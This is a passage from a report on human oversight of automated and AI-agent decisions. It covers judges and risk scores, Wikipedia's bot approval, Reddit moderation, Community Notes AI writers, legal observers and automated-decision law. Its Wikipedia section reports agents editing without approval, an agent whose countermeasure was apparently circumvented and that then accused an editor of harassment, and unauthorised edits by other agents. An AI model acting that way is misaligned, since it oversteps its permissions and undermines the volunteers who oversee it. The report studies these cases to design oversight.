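Judges often ignore risk scores. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider these scores in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, calculated that judges would have released 90% of defendants immediately without requiring money if they had followed the recommendations, but they released 29%. The law changed decisions at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges were more likely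 to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

These judges clearly did not just follow the algorithm, but their independence did not make them accurate. When a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court, so *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges who were stricter and more lenient with similar defendants. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to a striking recent event.

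*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) reports a different result from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw the risk score in some randomly chosen cases and not in others. The score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but following the tool alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, with or without the score. Overrides can therefore improve one tool's decisions and make another's worse, so an organisation can't assume that findings from elsewhere apply to its own agent and reviewers.

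The association will have the same trouble measuring its committee's refusals, because once a member blocks a grant, the applicant never gets the chance to show that the need was real. The software could at least prompt anyone who overrides the agent to name a fact the agent lacked, such as "the landlord confirmed the debt by phone". An impression like "seems suspicious" usually wouldn't count.

### Green's objection and the replies

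A law that requires human oversight may give false comfort if people so often approve bad recommendations and override good ones. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies from around the world. He finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore give governments cover to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms by making a human appear to be in charge.

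One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had used a risk score whose maker kept the formula secret. The court allowed such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because judges remained free to disregard the scores. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, that freedom protects defendants much less than the court assumed.

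Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Under such a rule, Poland's labour ministry would have had to show in advance that busy clerks could spot a wrong profile.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis. They warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They propose spreading oversight over several layers. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns over weeks and can have the system retrained, and a third enforces the law and contracts. Someone who looked at a month of results could have noticed that single mothers in Poland landed in the third group more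 often than others, which a clerk who saw one applicant at a time could not. Layered oversight answers the complaint that individual reviewers miss things, but Gaube and colleagues have not shown that organisations that adopt their framework do better.

Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list others, such as explaining a decision, treating the people affected with dignity, and slowing a process down. A committee member who meets a refused applicant may be worth having even if they correct few of the agent's mistakes. This makes Green's test more precise, because an organisation would first have to say what its reviewer is for. The reply doesn't justify having a reviewer whose stated job is to prevent errors but who doesn't prevent them.

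Requiring proof in advance may also be impractical, because the studies of judges reached different conclusions in different places, and an agency may learn how its own staff behave only once they use the tool. The agency could gather some of the evidence at little risk by running a limited trial in which it records the algorithm's recommendations but staff make decisions without seeing them. A second trial would have to test how staff behave when they see the recommendations.

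### Who takes the blame

A human in the loop can also protect the system's makers from blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its owners.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it much worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and the indirect reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. Managers had also known for weeks about the recurring blockage that set off the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Elish doesn't deny that the operators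 made mistakes, but she argues that they alone were blamed when others had shaped the choices they faced.

The Patriot cases only partly support her argument. The officer in the F/A-18 case fits her description well, if Hawley is right about the reprimand. But the Tornado case shows that a careful investigation can look beyond the people closest to the accident. US investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the British inquiry listed faults in the software, the rules, the training and the aircraft.

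Sometimes the nearest person also deserves some of the blame. Elish opens her article with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. That outcome supports Elish's worry about who gets blamed, even though the driver did have some control and failed to use it.

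Reviewers who face no consequences have less reason to read what they approve. Penalising only one kind of mistake is also dangerous. The Polish clerks expected trouble for overriding the computer but none for agreeing with it. An organisation can treat wrong approvals and wrong refusals alike, and hold reviewers responsible only for what they had the time, information and power to prevent. To do that fairly, it needs a record of what was on the reviewer's screen, how many other proposals were waiting, and whether the reviewer could realistically have refused.

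## Moderators as holders

Moderators are the people most likely to be online when an agent makes a mistake in public. On the association's forum, a moderator may notice within minutes that the agent has started deleting jokes, while the committee may hear about it a week later. Moderators also know the members and their jokes. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that volunteer moderators were generally fair in what they removed and more flexible in their judgement than bots enforcing fixed rules.

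According to the same study, more moderation work may make moderators more biased about the content they see, so asking volunteers to approve an agent's actions as well could make their other decisions worse. A moderator who took part in an argument is a poor judge of whether the agent should have deleted it. Few moderators have legal training, and many have no mandate from the members. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider uses the term "implicit feudalism" for the way online communities tolerate centralised power with little accountability.

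### Starting and stopping a bot on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers were controlling automated editors long before language models could write articles. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, a bot that edits pages needs approval for each of its tasks:

1. The bot's operator files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done.
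2. Other editors comment and ask questions.
3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with programming experience, usually authorises a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. The group approves the task, declines it or extends the trial.
5. A bureaucrat, a volunteer who can grant special rights to accounts, marks the account as a bot.

Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group can skip a bot's trial if the task is simple and uncontroversial, but whether this is safe depends on who is in the group. In early 2008, Wikipedia ended an experiment with a new way of joining after a self-nominated member speedily approved a bot that broke policy, according to The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008). Under the later policy, candidates must advertise their nominations on several noticeboards, and an uninvolved bureaucrat closes the discussion after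 seven days.

Stopping a bot is much easier. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, although the policy does not require one. An editor who sees serious damage should try the button first and then contact the operator. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, the editor can ask an administrator to block the bot's account. Administrators are experienced volunteers who can delete pages and block users, and the English Wikipedia has roughly 800 of them. Any of them may block a bot that has no approval or goes beyond what was approved. A slower public review can then withdraw the bot's approval or add conditions.

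One person can therefore stop a bot, but starting one takes a request, usually a trial, and the group's consent. This makes sense because a mistaken stop usually only delays useful work, while a faulty bot can damage many pages before anyone notices. At the normal speed limit of 20 edits a minute, checking every edit would keep nearly three people busy full time if each decision took eight seconds, as it did for participants in Yan's experiment. So operators must run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for people to review the edits when necessary.

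Under the policy, unsupervised bots also should not normally make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling. The community can make an exception if it accepts the error rate in advance, as it has for bots that undo vandalism.

Bots with administrator powers go through two reviews. The community decides whether it wants the task done, and the approvals group checks the code. The operator must already be an administrator, and the bot normally loses its powers if the operator does. A similar rule at the association would stop moderators from using the agent to do things they aren't authorized to do themselves.

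### What Wikipedia decided about AI agents

Approving each task works well for a bot that repeats the same one, but an AI agent may choose its own tasks. In March 2026, the account TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and created several articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and that the account then disclosed it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. One editor used a countermeasure that silenced the agent, and another blocked the account. Gizmodo reports that the block was for running unapproved bot scripts, so the existing rules were enough to block the agent once somebody noticed it.

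Days later, the agent answered a question on its discussion page, where blocked users can usually still write. An editor tried the countermeasure again, but it failed, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then posted a complaint accusing that editor of harassment, and Wikipedia's volunteers removed its access to the page too. The complaint may not have been entirely the agent's idea, since its operator later said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience.

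The countermeasure depended on how the operator had built the agent, but Wikipedia's own software enforced the block. The association's moderators likewise need a switch that cuts off the agent's access to the forum. The accused editor could not fairly have ruled on the complaint, so moderators also need somebody independent to turn to.

A 2025 Wikipedia policy lets an administrator quickly delete AI-generated articles that meet certain criteria, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions. The earlier guideline had covered only new articles. Reports about AI text had been overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

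More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing if a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. In this report's terms, writing an article is now a reserved decision, though software can help with the wording. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that the site does not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Unlike the volunteers' decision in March, his view was not binding.

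A ban does not help volunteers recognise an agent that hides what it is. The Wikipedian points out that an agent can edit at a human pace, so its speed may not give it away. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported unauthorised activity, including edits to its wikis, by agents it believed OpenAI operated (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all the edits were tests on pages that general readers do not see. The Foundation found the activity through its own investigation. A public approval process only works for operators who apply, so stopping the others requires detecting their agents.

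The chat network Libera.Chat requires people to assume that a language model might take any action its harness allows (*Monthly General Meeting, July 2026*, 2026). Bots need permission from a channel's operators before joining, and the network's staff can ban software that is prone to breaking the rules. Local moderators therefore control their own channels without having to deal with the same faulty software one channel at a time. Agents kept arriving anyway, and several of the people running them sent emails suggesting they thought the policy did not apply to their software.

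### Fixed rules and discretion on Reddit

Reddit's AutoModerator immediately applies rules that moderators set. For example, a rule can delete all comments that contain a certain word or report them to the moderators. Moderators then review flagged posts, answer complaints and handle cases that no rule covers.

Schneider calls AutoModerator's actions deterministic, because the same input always produces the same result. Writing the rules and settling disputes are nondeterministic, because they need interpretation. Members can predict how a fixed rule will apply, and they know it applies equally to a moderator's friends. A person using discretion can notice that a forbidden word appeared in a joke or a quotation. Schneider argues that working governance systems seem to need both fixed rules and discretion.

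AutoModerator also creates work. Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 16 moderators and found that the tool made moderation more efficient but fundamentally changed the job and could add unnecessary tasks, as described in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) notes that moderators often have to review AutoModerator's deletions and handle complaints. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), the tool does not necessarily reduce workloads, because moderators must keep updating its rules as people's language changes and correspond with many wrongly banned users.

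Suppose the association's moderators remove 100 posts a day at 30 seconds each, which takes 50 minutes. If the agent removes them instead, but four removals are wrong and each leads to a complaint that takes ten minutes to handle, the moderators still spend 40 minutes. With five complaints, they save no time, even before they update any rules. The forum may still benefit because spam disappears sooner, but the committee shouldn't assume that the moderators have time for a second queue.

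Schneider used to argue that online governance should rest on deterministic software. He now reluctantly suggests that a "constitutional agent" might work better. A community would write its rules and values in ordinary language, and an AI agent with administrator powers would apply them. People without technical skills could then change how their community works, which is difficult when the rules are in code.

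A language model would be harder for moderators to correct than AutoModerator. When AutoModerator deletes the wrong post, they can find the rule responsible and fix it. A language model may treat the same post differently the next time, and correcting its instructions may not correct its behaviour. The more discretion an agent has, the more its community needs a fixed way to overrule it. Schneider's proposal allows for this, for example through a supermajority vote that can override the agent.

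### Notes that AI drafts and people approve

Community Notes, on the social network X, separates drafting from approval. Contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Its algorithm models each rating roughly as

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's slant.

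The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, and in practice these viewpoints correspond closely to political left and right. If only left-leaning raters like a note, the algorithm attributes their ratings to viewpoint and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when raters on both sides like the note, because viewpoint can't explain their agreement. X publishes the note once its score passes a threshold.

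Since September 2025, X has allowed people outside the company to connect AI writers that propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain how these writers qualify. Software checks a new writer's 50 most recent notes for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish a note for rating. After that, the number of notes a writer can submit depends on its record:

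hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all notes counted.

The count leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. On Wikipedia, people decide whether a bot may start work, while on X, software makes that decision and people judge every note. The quota protects raters' time by allowing fewer notes from writers with low hit rates.

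This is an approval point with a quorum, and a note stays hidden by default. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of the notes without a verdict have fewer. Many notes therefore fail because too few people rated them, which is little evidence of their quality.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, found in June 2026 that their AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. It saves raters' time partly by deleting notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after three ratings. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, it was first 60% of the time.

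Even so, only about one in ten of the posts for which it submitted notes ended up displaying one of them. People also remained important as writers, since 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI-written proposal. Miller and colleagues were evaluating their own product, and a "helpful" rating measures agreement among raters, which is related to accuracy but not the same.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a different AI writer for three months. They compared its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. Raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters with more extreme views, especially on the right.

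But X showed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. This partly reflects timing. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and earlier notes collect more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18). The difference in how many would have qualified for display was too small to be reliable.

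The two studies differ on speed mainly because their writers saw posts at different times. Li and Bakker's writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. The company's writer also used a much larger feed that needed less evidence of demand. The median post was about three hours old when it appeared in that feed, compared with ten hours in the smallest feed.

Raters often thought the AI should not have written a note. They chose "not needed" in 37% of the at least partly negative ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. Li and Bakker found that the AI often took jokes, satire or opinions literally and tried to correct them. A moderator who knows the community is well placed to catch this kind of mistake.

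The association has too few moderators to copy Community Notes directly. If each decision needed 10 ratings, 10 of its 12 moderators would have to respond every time. It could instead require approval from two moderators who often disagree before a controversial post is removed. That would take more time than one approval but would offer some protection against a moderator who wants to silence the other side.

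### Which powers suit moderators

Suppose the agent starts suspending 30 new accounts an hour on a Saturday night. Spammers may be attacking the forum, or the agent may have mistaken a group of genuine new members for spammers. The committee can't look into it until morning, but a moderator can switch off the agent's power to suspend accounts.

As with Turan's escalation thresholds, how sure the moderator needs to be depends on how bad each error is. If wrongly suspending a member is four times as bad as leaving a spammer active overnight, the moderator should act once the chance that the agent is wrong exceeds 20%. They don't need to think the agent is probably wrong, because the committee can turn the power back on in the morning, so fast temporary stops suit moderators. A permanent ban needs much stronger evidence, because nobody may look at it again.

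| Problem on the forum | A moderator can act alone to | Someone else should decide whether to |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suspends many new accounts | Switch off suspensions for 24 hours and restore accounts | Ban anyone permanently |
| The agent deletes harmless jokes | Restore the posts and pause the rule that caught them | Change the forum's rules on acceptable speech |
| A member says they have found a fraudulent grant | Send the evidence to the committee | Pay or refuse the grant |
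| The agent removes criticism of a moderator | Ask an uninvolved moderator to review it | Change moderators' powers or discipline one of them |

Moderators can usually be the ones to approve restoring a post that the agent removed, because they can remove it again. But if the post contains a member's home address or hardship application, restoring it even briefly could do lasting harm. Moderators should leave those posts hidden until someone with the necessary legal knowledge has checked them.

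Temporary powers also need a limit on renewal. A moderator who can renew a 24-hour suspension every day can in effect ban someone permanently. After the first day, an extension should need a different person's approval, and the suspended member should be able to appeal to someone other than the moderator who suspended them.

Moderators should not control grants, because they see neither the applications nor the accounts and have no mandate to spend members' money. They know when the forum's rules produce absurd results, so they should be able to propose changes and adjust small details such as a list of spam words. But they shouldn't be able to rewrite the rules that limit their own powers. Similarly, Reddit's moderators write and enforce their communities' rules, while the company's staff enforce a code of conduct for moderators.

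## Legal observers as holders

A legal observer is someone with legal knowledge who watches decisions without running the operation. The association's lawyer does not delete posts, pay grants or stand for election, so they can ask whether a decision was lawful without having to defend it or work through a queue. An observer can have one of four levels of power to act on an unlawful decision.

### Four strengths of power

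Suppose the agent proposes to remove 30 posts as defamatory, and the observer notices that most of them simply criticise the committee's spending.

| Power | What the observer can do | If the committee disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| See and record | Read the file and report on it to the members | The posts come down |
| Demand reasons | Require a written explanation of what is defamatory in each post | The posts come down, but the committee has to defend its reasons |
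| Suspend pending review | Keep the posts up for a few days while somebody else decides | The reviewer settles it |
| Veto | Keep the posts up for good | The posts stay up |

The first two powers leave the decision with the committee, so they work only if someone else, such as a court or the members, acts on what the observer has written. Most existing legal observers have at most these two powers.

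Protest legal observers have the least power. Since 1968, the National Lawyers Guild, an association of progressive lawyers in the United States, has trained volunteers to watch the police at demonstrations. The volunteers note times, badge numbers and arrests. They answer to the Guild and cannot give orders to anyone, but their notes can become evidence in court. They are not neutral, because the Guild uses the notes to defend protesters.

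Data protection officers advise organisations on privacy law and monitor whether they follow it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to have one. The officer reports directly to top management, which may not tell them how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. The organisation does not have to follow the officer's advice, but EU guidelines recommend that it write down its reasons when it doesn't.

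A court-appointed monitor answers to a judge. American judges have appointed monitors to check whether police departments are carrying out reforms that a court ordered or a city agreed to. The monitor's recommendations don't bind the department by themselves, but the judge can turn them into orders. The recommendations would have much less influence if they went only to the police chief.

Military legal advisers work inside the organisation they advise. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to make legal advisers available to commanders. The United States has not joined, but its armed forces have their own lawyers, called judge advocates. A judge advocate can tell a commander that a strike would be unlawful, but the commander decides and is responsible for the result. Federal law forbids officials from interfering with the independent advice of the services'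 top lawyers, but it did not protect their jobs. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders.

### When the law requires a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which matters to the association because hardship grant applicants often mention an illness.

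*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes 2017 guidelines from European regulators under which human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, so having somebody sign each decision is not enough. The regulators also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. The European Commission has since tried to change that reading, but the planned amendments to the GDPR are not yet law. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), national governments agreed only their negotiating position in October 2026.

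The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it withheld the details as a trade secret and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing the case noted that, on this argument, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

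The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's account that lenders nearly always refused applicants with poor scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In 2025, the CJEU added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must take any claim of trade secrecy to the authorities or a court instead of using it to refuse an explanation.

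If the association's agent scores hardship applications and the committee nearly always follows the scores, a court applying the SCHUFA judgment might treat the scoring as the decision, even with seven signatures on every refusal. A high rate of agreement wouldn't prove this on its own, but the committee would want records of what its members examined and when they departed from the score.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. The decisions concerned drivers' accounts rather than money. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, reports that Uber's software had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without human intervention. Some deactivations were temporary, but drivers could not earn during them. Uber says its policies include human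 review and that it will appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A suspension from the association's forum would usually matter less, unless a member finds work there.

### Duties elsewhere, and when they start

Britain has moved from a general ban to permission with safeguards, except where the decision uses sensitive data. Since 5 February 2026, UK law has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, spells out what that involvement requires in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should

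- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The review must come before the decision takes effect, and it must cover every decision about a person. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because the decisions nobody checks remain solely automated. By the same reasoning, a veto window would not count as human involvement if it closed before anyone opened the file. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

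California uses a shorter test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output "without human involvement". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a human is involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Covered businesses must tell people about the technology in advance, let them opt out in many cases, and give them access to information about its use.

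The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design certain "high-risk" systems. Under *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt if the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match may do the most harm in those settings.

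Some of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need were late, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 |
| UK rules on automated decisions | In force since February 2026, with the ICO's final guidance still to come |
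| California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses already using the technology must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

### Competence, information, time and authority

These rules set much the same test. A reviewer must understand what the system does, see the facts behind the decision, have time to consider them, and have the authority to change the outcome. All of the rules include this authority. According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator added in a 2025 draft that reviewers must actually use it when a case calls for it.

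These rules are least explicit about time. None sets a minimum, but nobody can weigh the relevant facts in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged. A committee member with one free hour and 40 applications has 90 seconds for each, which is probably too little time to read the attachments.

The association can't meet this test by pointing to its legal observer, who reads only some of the files. Somebody on the committee has to consider each refusal properly. The observer can check whether that is happening, for example by comparing when a member opened a file with when they rejected it.

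The test also gives organisations an incentive to claim that they have a real reviewer, because in the EU, Britain and California, meaningful human involvement exempts a decision from some of the rules. A reviewer can have all four qualities and still make poor decisions, because the test covers the conditions for good judgement but not how often the reviewer is right.

### Whether overseers correct discrimination

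Preventing discrimination is one of the main reasons lawmakers require human oversight, so it is a natural test of that oversight. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a large experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict from personal details who would do well.

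One version, the "generic" AI, used gender and nationality among its inputs. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither. In 2023, the researchers asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third the generic one. The researchers told the generic group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

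Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic AI about as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to favour men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

These professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An organisation that counted overrides would have considered them very independent, but their overrides did not remove the discrimination.

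A bias of this size is also very hard for the person making the decisions to notice. If an agent's advice leads reviewers to prefer the man in 55% of otherwise even choices between a man and a woman, it takes about 780 such choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias by the usual statistical standard. At 40 choices a month, that is more than a year and a half. An observer who can see the whole record has a chance of finding the pattern, which is a good reason to give observers at least that access.

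Human oversight was harder in the experiment than it would be in some real settings. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the generic AI was the more accurate predictor (about 91%, against 85% for the fair one), so they had a financial reason to follow it. Nobody had given them the job of preventing discrimination. In later interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An independent observer would not have this conflict of interest, but Gaudeul and colleagues did not test whether one would do better.

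People also have biases, so adding a human may replace one bias with another. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) uses as its benchmark an analysis of 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications. According to the paper's summary of that analysis, Black applicants received 0.68 times as many positive responses as comparable white applicants, disabled applicants received 0.59 times as many as applicants without a disability, and women received 1.04 times as many as men.

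Human oversight sometimes helps. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined how recruiters search for candidates and scored the results for gender fairness (higher is fairer). The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters had selected from them. Recruiters searching without AI scored 0.813, and the fairest sets came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for themselves. One plausible reason these results differ from the Commission's experiment is that the recruiters could add people the AI had left out, whereas Gaudeul's participants could only pick one of two.

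Part of the difficulty is deciding what a fair result is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an overseer would be bound by the fairness standard of the company that built the system, and argues that without an agreed correct outcome it is hard to tell whether the overseer has been biased. The association, for example, could give grants to the members in greatest need or make sure that every region gets a similar share. A lawyer can say which options the law allows, but the members have to choose among them, and they should do so before the observer starts looking for violations.

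### The case for a binding veto

Most legal observers can only advise, and an organisation can ignore their advice when doing so is popular. Suppose the association's most disliked member posts accurate facts about the hardship fund that embarrass the committee, and the agent proposes suspending that member. The moderators are tired of this person, and most of the 4,000 members would be glad to see them go. Nobody who depends on the members' goodwill has much reason to object. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" that an individual holds against the wishes of the majority, and on that view someone must be able to enforce the member's rights when the majority opposes it.

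A court or regulator may act too late. The French complaint against Uber, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, dates from 2020, and the fine came six years later. An observer with a veto could have stopped a driver's deactivation the same day.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, made the best-known argument against giving judges the last word on rights. He argued in 2006 that people disagree in good faith about what rights require, and that where democratic institutions work reasonably well, it is fairer to settle such disagreements by a vote in which everyone counts equally than to defer to a few unelected judges. He was writing about courts that strike down legislation, and did not extend the argument to courts that stop officials from breaking existing law. Similarly, an observer who blocks a suspension because it breaks the association's own rules is enforcing what the members decided.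 But if the observer blocks a rule change that the members voted for, Waldron's objection applies in full, and only a clear conflict with the law of the land would justify the veto.

### Caution, distance and money

The most common worry about legal observers with vetoes is that they will use them too much. Suppose that allowing an unlawful action does the members nine times as much harm as blocking a lawful one. The members are then better off if the observer vetoes any action with more than a 10% chance of being unlawful, or 1 ÷ (1 + 9). But the observer personally has much more to lose from a wrong approval than from a wrong veto. If a wrong approval is 99 times as bad for them, they will veto anything with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful. They will therefore block actions with a 1% to 10% chance, which the members would be better off allowing.

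Medical research offers a precedent for an independent veto. In the United States, most federally funded research on people needs approval from an ethics board, and the university's managers can't overrule a refusal. This veto protects patients from researchers who badly want their results, but it can also block harmless work. In 2007, Michigan hospitals stopped collecting data on a simple checklist that had sharply reduced deadly bloodstream infections, after the federal ethics regulator objected to how the researchers had obtained approval. The regulator let the work resume in early 2008.

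Better incentives can reduce this caution by giving the observer more to lose from a bad veto and less from a bad approval. The association could insure the observer against honest mistakes, though a professional reputation is hard to insure. It could also require each veto to name the rule that the action would break, and publish how many vetoes later reviews overturned. Most vetoes could be temporary, so that an action goes ahead after a week unless an independent reviewer confirms the objection.

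The observer may also misunderstand the community. A lawyer who reads "I'll kill you for that, Martin" in the log may see a criminal threat, while every moderator knows that the two members have been trading the same joke for years. Confining the observer to questions of law, and leaving the facts to people who know the forum, works for a rule such as "no suspension without notice". But law and fact can't always be separated, since whether a post counts as harassment depends on its context. Requiring the observer to ask an uninvolved moderator to explain the thread before vetoing would prevent some mistakes and take little effort.

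The hardest problem is money, because a committee that hires the observer, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract can get a friendlier lawyer without giving any orders. Hegseth's dismissals show that a legal guarantee of independent advice is weaker when the recipient can replace the adviser. Court appointment partly solves this, because the judge chooses the monitor even though the organisation under scrutiny usually pays. But monitors who bill by the hour can have the opposite incentive, since they earn more if the problems continue. In 2021, the US Justice Department responded to such concerns by calling for caps on monitors' fees in its police cases.

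The association's members could elect the observer for a single fixed term at a fee set in advance, with dismissal only by a vote of the members. Election brings back some of the dependence on popularity that the veto was supposed to avoid, but an observer who can't stand again has less reason to please anyone. A professional body or another association could appoint the observer instead, if one is willing.

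The observer's powers could vary by action. The observer could see the whole record, demand reasons for any suspension or refused grant, and pause anything that is hard to undo, such as publishing a member's personal details. The observer could also have a final veto over a short list of clear violations, including a suspension without notice or a grant refused because of the applicant's religion. If the observer paused an action not on the list, it would go to review.

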